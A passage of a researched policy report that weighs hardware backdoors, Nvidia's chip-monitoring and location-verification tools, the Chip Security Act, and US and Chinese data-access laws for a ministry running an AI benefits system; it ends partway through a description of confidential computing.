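- *Management controllers* are separate small computers on a server's main board. They let an administrator restart the machine or reinstall its software from far away. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in a widely used American controller that let them in without a password.
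- *Drivers* connect the operating system to a chip and have almost unlimited rights on the machine. Nvidia has published source code for part of its Linux driver since 2022, but the firmware that the driver loads remains closed.
- *Cryptographic standards* set out how products encrypt data. A weakness in a standard reaches every product that follows it, whichever country the maker comes from.
- *Shipments* pass through many hands, and someone can alter a device on its way to the customer without the manufacturer's knowledge.

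Telecom equipment also has a lawful interception function, which many countries require so that police can tap calls. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders switched on this function in Vodafone Greece's network and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The equipment came from Ericsson, a Swedish company, so avoiding American and Chinese suppliers would not have protected the Greek government.

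### Why inspection rarely settles the matter

A backdoor can need only a few of the tens of billions of transistors in an AI chip. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors could weaken a processor's random number generator without leaving a mark visible under an optical microscope. In 2016, a University of Michigan team manufactured a processor with a tiny hidden circuit. The circuit charged up when the chip ran a rare sequence of instructions, then gave the attacker full control. Both were research demonstrations, and nobody has publicly found such a backdoor in a commercial AI chip.

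Inspections fail more often because of ordinary problems than because of hidden circuits. A laboratory examines one unit, but an attacker may have altered another, and the next update replaces the software the laboratory approved.

Britain made the most thorough public attempt to overcome these problems. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010. Huawei owned and paid for it, but the centre's staff held British security clearances and could read Huawei's source code. A board led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published annual reviews of its work.

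The 2019 review described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering. One product contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, so fixing one copy could leave known flaws in the others. The centre could not reliably rebuild the finished software from the source code it had read, so it struggled to confirm that British networks were running that code. The board offered only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risk. The 2020 review reported flaws in broadband equipment so serious that operators had to take extraordinary steps to contain them.

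The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. That finding is meaningful because the centre had years of access that no other customer has had. But it offers limited reassurance, because careless code gives every intelligence service more flaws to exploit and makes a deliberate flaw easier to pass off as an accident. The defects also do not show that Huawei is worse than its rivals, which never went through a comparable public review. In 2018 alone, Cisco, the American network company, fixed several products that contained undocumented accounts or built-in passwords.

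### The record on both sides

Most of the well-known cases combine something that the evidence establishes with something that remains an allegation.

| Case | What the evidence establishes | What remains alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | US and West German intelligence owned the firm and sold weakened machines | Little of importance |
| Cisco routers | The US National Security Agency (NSA) opened shipments and installed implants | Any help from Cisco, which denied it |
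| Dual_EC generator | Its design allows a secret key that predicts the output | That the NSA held the key |
| Vodafone Italy | Huawei equipment had a remote login service that should have been off | That Huawei left it there for spying |
| Supermicro | Nothing about the boards themselves | That Chinese agents added spy chips |

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, many of which wanted equipment from a neutral supplier. The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought it in 1970 and had it sell machines whose codes they could break. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed this in 2020, drawing on the CIA's internal history. In the 1980s Crypto machines accounted for about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers read. Customers owned their machines and were free to examine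 them, but this did not protect them. In 1977 the company fired an engineer who had repaired the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission.

In the Cisco case, the NSA tampered with equipment in transit, without a corrupt supplier. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 NSA newsletter from the papers of Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. It described how staff diverted shipments of routers and servers to a secret site, installed implants, resealed the boxes and sent them on. A photograph showed staff opening a Cisco carton. Cisco's chief executive protested to President Obama.

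The same method would work on a Chinese router. The *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* also reported, based on the Snowden papers, that the NSA had broken into Huawei's own network, partly to learn how to exploit Huawei equipment in countries that avoided American products. The benefits ministry's Huawei network could therefore give both American and Chinese intelligence a way in.

In 2016 the security firm Kryptowire found that phone firmware from Shanghai Adups, a Chinese software company, was sending users' text messages and call logs to a server in China. The firmware was on about 120,000 BLU phones sold in the United States. Adups said it had written the feature for a Chinese client and that the BLU phones had received it by mistake.

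One of the most quoted stories about Chinese network equipment is weak evidence of spying. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Vodafone had found hidden backdoors in Huawei equipment in Italy between 2009 and 2011. Vodafone confirmed that it had found problems but said the "backdoor" was Telnet, an old remote login service that many manufacturers use for diagnostics, and that outsiders could not have reached it from the internet. It is fair to criticize Huawei for being slow to remove it. An open Telnet service is a vulnerability, but no public evidence shows that anyone used this one to spy.

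In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had secretly added chips the size of a grain of rice to server boards made for Supermicro, an American company, and that Apple and Amazon had found them. Apple and Amazon denied it in unusual detail. Bloomberg stood by the story and expanded it in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of Supermicro's co-founders with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) covers that smuggling case, which is unrelated to the spy-chip claim.

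The documented American cases are larger and more numerous than the Chinese ones, partly because American secrets leaked, through Snowden and the CIA history, and no comparable archive has come out of China's intelligence services. The public record is therefore better evidence of what states are willing to do than of which state does it more.

### Suspicion about cryptographic standards

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so a flaw in the generator that makes them can expose everything the keys protect. In 2006 the US standards institute NIST approved four random number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA.

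Dual_EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the digits of the *x*-coordinate of *sQ*, then takes the *x*-coordinate of *sP* as its next secret. Anyone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can take an output, try about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits to recover the point *sQ*, and multiply it by *d*. Since *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, the *x*-coordinate of the result is the next secret, which is enough to calculate every later output. Working out *d* from *P* and *Q* alone is not practical, but whoever chose the two points could have known it from the start.

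In 2007, two Microsoft engineers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever chose the constants in Dual_EC, a random number generator standardised by NIST, could hold a secret number that would let them predict its output. In 2013, newspapers reported that the Snowden papers indicated the NSA had deliberately weakened the generator. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening any product, and NIST dropped the generator in 2014. The suspicion is strong but unproved, because no published document shows that the NSA had the secret number.

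Others can take over such a weakness. In 2015 the American company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and outside researchers worked out that someone had changed Juniper's value of *Q*. Whoever did so could probably read customers' encrypted connections.

A related suspicion, about NIST's widely used elliptic curves, has weakened. The curves, adopted in 2000, depend on "seed" numbers that the NSA supplied without explanation. Some cryptographers feared that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its internal models had taken under half an hour to trace the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. Someone could in principle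 have tried many starting times, but that leaves much less freedom than picking any number. Nobody has shown a hidden weakness in these curves, whereas the design of Dual_EC has an obvious place for a secret key.

### China's complaint about the H20 chip

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain what the regulator called backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit within US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and American experts who had supposedly described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

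Neither the lawmakers' bill nor the expert literature was evidence about the H20. The bill had not passed, and the literature was mostly proposals. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a critic of the bill, describes two proposals from January 2024. RAND suggested a chip that would do only a limited amount of processing before the user had to renew a licence, and CNAS suggested similar controls.

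Nvidia replied within a week that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The company argued that hackers would exploit any such feature. Later that year it told Reuters that no feature in its processors lets Nvidia or a remote actor disable them, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. Nvidia had a commercial reason to deny the charge, and Beijing had reasons to make it, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

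No one has publicly demonstrated a kill switch or a hidden access route in the H20, so the charge remains an allegation. Later disclosures have concerned location tracking. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they expected smugglers to divert to China. These physical trackers were in the packaging or servers and did not rely on the chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software for its data-centre chips. It again denied that the chips have kill switches or backdoors, and also denied that they have "hardware tracking technology". That denial does not rule out software that helps to locate a chip.

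### Locating a chip by signal delay

Satellite positioning works badly inside data centres and is easy to fake. The main alternative for locating a chip is to measure how long it takes to answer a signal from a trusted "landmark" server at a known place. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method, drawing on Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

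Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of delay. A reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China, because even the southern tip of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometres away.

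A quick reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, because its owner cannot make a signal travel faster than light. A slow reply may mean only that the connection is bad or that the owner has delayed it. Cable detours and equipment also add delay, so the chip is normally closer than the limit suggests. The test is harder near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply in well under 2 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China.

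CSET estimates that chip location verification can be accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, puts the figure at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). Both are precise enough to identify the country in most cases, but not to reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. The method also cannot show who is renting the chip, and someone who extracted a chip's secret key could have another machine answer in its place.

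The cost looks modest. IAPS estimated in 2025 that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have tried the method on Nvidia's H100 chip using servers that Google already rents out, so delay checking has been demonstrated, although not yet at global scale.

### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence reports

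Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, was voluntary when the company announced it in December 2025. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. The November announcement gave no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for refusing.

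A small program, or agent, on each server collects data from the chips on power use, temperature, workload, memory traffic, errors and software versions. According to *Architecture*, part of Nvidia's technical documentation, it also reads the state of the host machine, including its processor, memory, disks, network and operating system. The agent sends this to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the operator sees it on a dashboard. The documentation lists remote sending as optional, but a neocloud that has to prove where its chips are would presumably have to send some data.

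On the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service also performs *attestation*, which shows that a chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. The chip signs measurements of its own firmware, and Nvidia's server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia runs these checks daily or on demand. The system locates chips using server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

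Operators can use the resulting records in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said whether the bureau will receive data outside audits. So the information goes first to an American company, and at least some of it can then reach the US government.

Nothing Nvidia has published suggests that Fleet Intelligence can disable a chip. The company describes the agent as read-only and unable to change a processor's settings, and it has published the agent's source code, so outsiders can check that claim. This check does not cover the driver and firmware, which Nvidia also updates and which have far more control over the chip. Fleet Intelligence also does not fit the definition of a backdoor, because Nvidia has announced what it does.

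The benefits ministry's current cloud belongs to a large US company that the neocloud requirement does not cover. If the ministry moved to a specialised domestic provider to reduce its exposure to the United States, data about its machines would start going to Nvidia. According to the published description, that data includes how hard the chips are working and when, but not claimants' files or the model's answers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund acknowledges that power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model. This matters little for benefits claims but could be sensitive for a defence ministry.

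Buyers may accept monitoring in exchange for chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server company with a hub in Malaysia, told CRN his firm would install Nvidia's software if it helped customers get approval for chips. A US rule on remote access to chips had just tightened licensing for Malaysia and four other countries.

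### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon turn part of this company policy into law. Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved a revised version in March 2026. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval supporters needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act now has a good chance of becoming law. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December.

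*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June, is the best guide to its likely content. The amendment would give the Commerce Secretary one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent abroad, whereas the 2025 bill allowed only 180 days. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

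On-site audits would qualify as a mechanism without any signal from the chip, as would regular confirmation by a US-headquartered company that it still controls the chips. Location checks by signal delay would also qualify. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For the ministry's present cloud, confirmation from the US owner might be enough, while a domestic operator might have to accept inspectors or location checks. The Secretary could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user. The regulations would have to explain how all this applies in countries whose laws restrict the export of data.

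The clause on kill switches does not forbid them, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents similar wording as an explicit prohibition. It provides only that nothing in the section may be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The same list preserves the Secretary's other powers under export law. The June text also requires annual studies of stronger mechanisms, including any method that the Secretary considers suitable for preventing unauthorised use. A later Secretary who wanted a remote shutdown function would need legal authority from elsewhere, but the Act would not prevent this.

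Supporters mainly point to the scale of smuggling. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a case in which defendants allegedly set out dummy servers in a warehouse to deceive inspectors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling at a Senate hearing on 3 December. The Action Fund also argues that if Washington cannot tell where chips go, it will restrict sales to whole regions, so verification could make it easier for honest buyers in third countries to get chips.

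The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned in 2025 that a location feature could give attackers a new way into chips that hospitals and governments use. It compared the plan with the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with an official backdoor, in which a researcher soon found a serious flaw. The comparison fits a kill switch much better than a delay check, which reads no data and needs no control over the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). However, staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that they could build the mechanisms, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That undercuts the claim of infeasibility,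 though the account comes from Foster, a sponsor of the bill, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

Some people think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that its "periodic" inspections would give smugglers time to prepare and that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years. Rehman has no legal training, but readers can easily check the dates against the bill's text.

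Foster plans a further bill that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect, which would matter more to a foreign government than anything in the Act. If an American authority issued the licence, refusing to renew it would work much like a kill switch. The critics' fear of a kill switch is therefore reasonable as a forecast, even though the June text does not require one.

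### Remote visibility in Huawei's Ascend systems

Far less is public about Huawei's AI hardware. Huawei sells its Ascend chips in servers that have their own management controller, and its tools send temperature, power use and error data to the owner's monitoring system. This resembles the part of Fleet Intelligence that runs on the customer's premises. The rest of Fleet Intelligence, a compulsory report to the manufacturer that government auditors can use, has no publicly known Chinese counterpart. Beijing has also had less reason to want one, since it is not trying to keep Ascend chips away from a rival.

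The lack of a known reporting requirement is weak evidence that Ascend systems are private. No institution has published a study of them comparable to the British reviews of Huawei's telecom equipment. Independent researchers could examine the systems more freely outside China, but few operate there.

Vendor staff may be a more important route into these systems than software. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Huawei had sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices to help it train a model on Ascend chips, and that the training run still failed. A ministry with much less expertise than DeepSeek would probably need Huawei's staff on site or connected remotely, and an engineer with administrator rights can see more than temperature monitoring reveals.

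Before buying Ascend servers, the ministry could run a few behind a firewall that records and blocks every outgoing connection, and ask Huawei to explain each attempt. The same test is worth running on Nvidia servers. For Fleet Intelligence, the ministry could compare the traffic with the published source code.

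## How government data can leave

A firewall can catch a server that contacts its manufacturer, but claimants' files mostly leave the benefits system through connections the ministry has allowed. Someone can steal the files on the way, a supplier can collect them under its terms of service, or a government can order a supplier to hand them over.

### The copies one claim leaves behind

Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit. A caseworker uploads her form and a doctor's letter, which cross the Huawei-built network to the US-owned cloud region. The AI application then searches the ministry's database for her earlier claims, a step called *retrieval*, and combines the relevant passages with the new files and its standing instructions in one prompt. The prompt may therefore contain more about her than the new files do.

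Data remains in several places after the model drafts a decision. The application logs the prompt and the draft so that staff can handle appeals, and the cloud service records who connected and when. Backups duplicate both, sometimes in another country. When the software crashes, the contractor may send a supplier a diagnostic file containing whatever was in memory, or let a support engineer log in. The contractor also fine-tuned the model on old cases, and the model can memorise pieces of them, so its weights need the same protection as the cases.

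| Data | Where it is | What the US cloud company could hand over | What a Chinese supplier could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files on their way to the cloud | Huawei-built network | Everything, once the files arrive | With remote access, who connects and when; content only if unencrypted |
| Prompt and retrieved records | Memory of the cloud's servers and chips | Everything, during processing | Nothing from a local copy; everything if the ministry uses the developer's own service |
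| Logs and backups | Cloud storage | Everything, if the company holds the encryption keys | Nothing, unless a tool forwards them |
| Support sessions and diagnostic files | Suppliers' support desks | Whatever its engineers saw or received | Network settings, and any traffic Huawei's engineers recorded |
| Fine-tuning cases and adapted weights | Contractor's machines and cloud storage | Everything in the cloud | Nothing, unless the contractor shares them |

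The ministry can reduce this exposure cheaply. It can delete prompt text from its logs after the appeal period, keep backups in the country, remove names from the cases used for fine-tuning, and use invented claims when reproducing faults for support staff. These steps help protect the data from any thief, vendor or foreign court.

### Theft from networks

The best-documented recent theft of telecom data did not depend on Chinese equipment. In late 2024 the White House said that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group the US government ties to China's Ministry of State Security, had broken into at least nine American telecom companies. The group took the call records of more than a million people, many of them around Washington, and listened to the calls of a much smaller number of politicians and officials. It also reached the systems that telecom companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, the kind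 of function that intruders abused at Vodafone Greece.

In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries published a joint warning about the campaign, and the FBI put the number of affected countries at about 80. The agencies said the intruders got in through publicly known flaws in products from American firms, including Cisco, and named three Chinese technology companies as suppliers to China's military and intelligence services. Beijing denies involvement. The intrusions are documented, but some of the evidence about who ordered them remains classified. Still, a joint finding by agencies from 13 countries is much stronger than an accusation from Washington alone.

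For the benefits ministry, a missing update on the telecom company's routers may therefore matter as much as who made them. An intruder in the network could read the woman's files only if the connection between the local office and the cloud were unencrypted. Ordinary phone calls between caseworkers and claimants usually are unencrypted. Even without the audio, call records would show who had called a disability or refugee helpline.

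American agencies have also taken data in transit. In 2013 the *Washington Post* reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had tapped the private cables between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. Some of that traffic was unencrypted because it travelled on the companies' own lines. Backups copied between cloud regions travel over the same kind of cable, although the large cloud companies now encrypt that traffic. Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that covers American intelligence collection abroad, allows this kind of tapping without any demand that the company could contest, and the company may not know it is happening.

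Commentators often cite the African Union's headquarters as proof that a Chinese supplier stole a government's data. China paid for the building in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012, and Huawei supplied much of its IT equipment. In January 2018 *Le Monde* reported, citing anonymous insiders, that the building's servers had sent data to Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. for five years. The newspaper said technicians noticed the pattern in January 2017. The Union then bought new servers, turned down a Chinese offer to configure them, and found microphones hidden in desks and walls.

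China's ambassador called the story absurd, and the chair of the African Union Commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, also rejected it. The Union had reason to avoid a quarrel with a major donor, so its denial does not settle the matter. But the claim is still an allegation, because nobody has published the traffic logs, which might distinguish theft from a badly configured remote backup. *Le Monde*'s account also does not show that Huawei knew of any transfers. A later incident at the same headquarters has better support. In December 2020 Reuters reported, from an internal memo, that Japanese researchers had warned the Union that suspected Chinese hackers were stealing footage from its security cameras.

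### Collection by the vendor

Data can leave without a break-in when users send it themselves. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission examined DeepSeek's chatbot app for the period from 15 January to 15 February 2025, when new downloads stopped. It found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without the users' consent, according to the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia (*China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025).

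DeepSeek sent what people typed into its chatbot, along with device and network information, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance. Users could not opt out of having their prompts used for training, according to MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025). The Express Tribune reported that DeepSeek told the regulator it had used Volcano to improve the app and had blocked the transfer of prompts from 10 April. The regulator recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts already sent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy on 28 April and resumed downloads after accepting some of the recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

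These transfers are documented, but the regulator treated them as a privacy violation and did not report that the Chinese government had received anything. Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* reports that Nam Seok, who led the investigation division, said ChatGPT also sends data abroad and that DeepSeek's fault was failing to inform users or get permission. Consent matters legally, but it would have done little to protect a ministry, because two Chinese companies would still have held the prompts and Chinese authorities could have demanded them from either.

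Thieves also target stored prompts. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It contained over a million log entries, including chat histories.

American vendors keep prompts too, and a lawsuit can require them to do so for longer. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those that users had deleted, as possible evidence in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against the company. That duty lasted until late September and did not cover OpenAI's Enterprise customers, or software customers whose contracts said that the company would store nothing.

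None of this collection happens when the ministry runs its own copy of a Chinese model and blocks outgoing connections from the software around it. The exception is an assistant with web search, which might put a claimant's name or illness into a search query. If an American inference provider hosts a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek still receives nothing, but the prompts become subject to US law.

### What each state can order

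Two American and two Chinese laws matter most for a supplier that already holds the data.

| Law | Who can receive an order | What the state needs | How anyone can contest it | Whether the customer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act (US, 2018) | Communication and cloud companies under US jurisdiction | For content, a judge's warrant based on probable cause of a crime | The company can ask a US court to cancel or narrow it | The company may tell the customer unless a court orders silence |
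| Section 702 (US, 2008) | Communication service providers, including cloud companies | A yearly court approval of the programme, with no separate order for each target | The company can go to a secret court | Almost never |
| National Intelligence Law (China, 2017) | Any organisation or citizen | A request from an intelligence agency | A complaint about abuse of power; the law sets out no court challenge | No; those who help must keep the secret |
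| Data Security Law (China, 2021) | Any organisation or individual with relevant data | A police or state security request, after internal approval | The law sets out no court challenge and fines those who refuse | The law requires no notice |

The CLOUD Act covers data in a company's "possession, custody, or control", wherever the company stores it. Investigators need a warrant to get content, and a judge must first find reasonable grounds to think that the data contain evidence of a crime under US jurisdiction, according to Senator Olivia Richard's report for the French Senate's law committee, *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (2025). They can sometimes get names, connection times and other records that are not content without meeting that standard.

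The CLOUD Act gives companies a specific right to object that complying with an order would break foreign law, but only if the foreign country has an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia were the first to have one. If the country has no agreement, a judge can weigh the conflict but need not defer to the foreign law.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies collect the communications of non-Americans abroad for intelligence purposes, without any link to a crime, and compel American companies to help. US intelligence estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A target can be an organisation, so a ministry's accounts could qualify if the agencies expected to learn foreign intelligence from them. Most benefit claims would be of no intelligence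 interest, but files on refugees or former soldiers might be.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. A transition rule keeps existing orders in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the latest yearly certification in March, which lets the agencies go on collecting until 17 March 2027. Companies can still challenge an order in that court, but in 2008 it ruled that orders issued under an earlier surveillance law still bound a company after the law had expired. The court can hold companies in contempt if they refuse to comply.

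According to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026), some members of Congress want to renew the section through the annual defence bill, which may also carry the Chip Security Act. Their opponents want a warrant requirement, but only for searches of Americans' messages, so it would not help a third country.

If Congress does nothing, US agencies will generally need a court order for each target after the certification expires. To get one, they will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would protect an ordinary claimant abroad against this form of collection but do little for the ministry, because FISA defines a foreign government and its components as foreign powers.

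Chinese law imposes broader duties with less clear limits. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support national intelligence work in accordance with the law and to keep its secrets. Article 10 allows intelligence agencies to operate inside and outside China. Richard cites a concern from an earlier Senate inquiry into TikTok that the two articles together could let Chinese intelligence obtain foreigners' data through Chinese companies. Obstructing intelligence work can lead to up to 15 days' detention.

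Huawei disputes the usual reading of China's National Intelligence Law. In 2018 it cited an opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun that Chinese law did not authorise the state to force Huawei to plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the question was whether a Chinese company could refuse a demand in practice, regardless of the law's wording. His objection is persuasive because the National Intelligence Law gives a company no independent court to turn to.

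No public document shows an order under this law for a foreign government's data, so the claim that Beijing has issued one remains an allegation, though a secret order might leave no trace. Much of the American system is also secret, but Washington publishes yearly counts of its targets, and companies have fought some demands in open court.

China's Data Security Law can also make it harder for a ministry to get its data back. Article 36 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. If the woman's claim had gone to DeepSeek's own service and a judge in her country ordered the company to hand it over, the company would need Beijing's permission to comply.

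### Why local storage leaves the duty in place

In 2013 Microsoft refused to comply with a US warrant for emails because it stored them in Ireland, and a US appeals court sided with it in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case. Under the Act, a US parent company that can retrieve data from a foreign subsidiary must do so when it receives a valid order, wherever the data is stored.

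On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, about data from UGAP, the central purchasing body for schools and town halls. Senators asked whether he could guarantee under oath that this data would never go to the US government without France's consent. He could not, according to heise's *Not sovereign*, but he said no such transfer had ever happened. He said Microsoft checks each request and can refuse one that has no proper legal basis, but must comply with a valid one and needs permission from the US authorities before telling the customer.

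His testimony is evidence of a legal duty but not of any actual disclosure. In May 2026 Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, told a National Assembly inquiry, also under oath, that Microsoft had never given a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Her statement is good evidence that criminal warrants for such data are rare, but weaker evidence about section 702 orders, because the American company must keep them secret and a manager in Paris might never hear of one.

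De Bilbao also told the inquiry that a judge must find evidence of a "serious" crime before ordering access to content. The CLOUD Act applies that test to requests from foreign governments under its agreements, not to American warrants.

Local law can forbid a company to transfer data that US law still requires it to hand over. Under Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign order for personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. A company that receives a US warrant not covered by such an agreement must break either EU or US law. The ministry's country may have no comparable rule, and a country with a small market has less power to make a company follow its law over US law.

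Moving control to a domestic company changes the legal position more than moving the servers does. The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs on Google's cloud technology, and Google has one observer seat with no vote or veto. Richard reports that cloud services with France's SecNumCloud security certificate, which covers protection from foreign law, cost 25 to 40 per cent more than the same provider's uncertified services.

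A ministry that postpones the choice may find it harder later. In 2019, France put its national health data platform on Microsoft's Azure cloud for what was meant to be two years. It was still there in July 2025, according to the Sénat's *L’urgence d’agir pour éviter la sortie de route*. Documents that the Sénat's inquiry obtained suggested that a French alternative would have met the security requirements but cost more and taken five to eight months longer. The inquiry expected the eventual move to cost far more than a protected service would have at the start.

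### Customer-held encryption keys

A company can hand over only the data it has. When a US grand jury subpoenaed the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal provided only the dates the account was created and last connected, because it could not read the user's messages. A cloud customer can get part of that protection by controlling the encryption keys.

Contract terms for encryption keys can sound alike but give a ministry very different amounts of control. With *provider-managed keys*, the cloud company can decrypt everything. With *customer-managed keys*, the ministry decides when to create or cancel a key, but the key usually stays in a service that the cloud company runs. With *external keys*, the ministry keeps the keys on a device in its own building, and the cloud company must send a request to that device each time it needs to decrypt something. Only external keys let the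 ministry see and refuse each use.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, considers encryption insufficient protection against foreign laws, mainly because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud too, according to Richard. De Bilbao testified that Microsoft does not hand over its customers' encryption keys. *Forbes* had reported in January 2026 that Microsoft, after receiving a warrant, gave the FBI recovery keys for the encrypted laptops of suspects in a fraud case. The suspects had stored those keys in Microsoft's cloud.

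External keys protect the woman's stored file, the logs and the backups, but not the prompt, because an ordinary server must hold it as readable text while the model works on it. An administrator at the cloud company could copy the text then, and an order could require the company to do so.

### Confidential computing and who must still be trusted

Confidential computing covers this remaining gap by isolating the work from the cloud company's own software. It works in four steps:

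1. The server's processor creates a sealed area of memory and encrypts it with a key that never leaves the processor.
2. By attestation, as in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the processor signs a report on the exact software it has loaded there.
3. A key server in the ministry's building compares the report with the expected values and releases the decryption key only if they match.
4. The processor decrypts the claim inside the sealed area and passes it to the AI chip over an encrypted link. The chip blocks outside access to its memory while the model runs.

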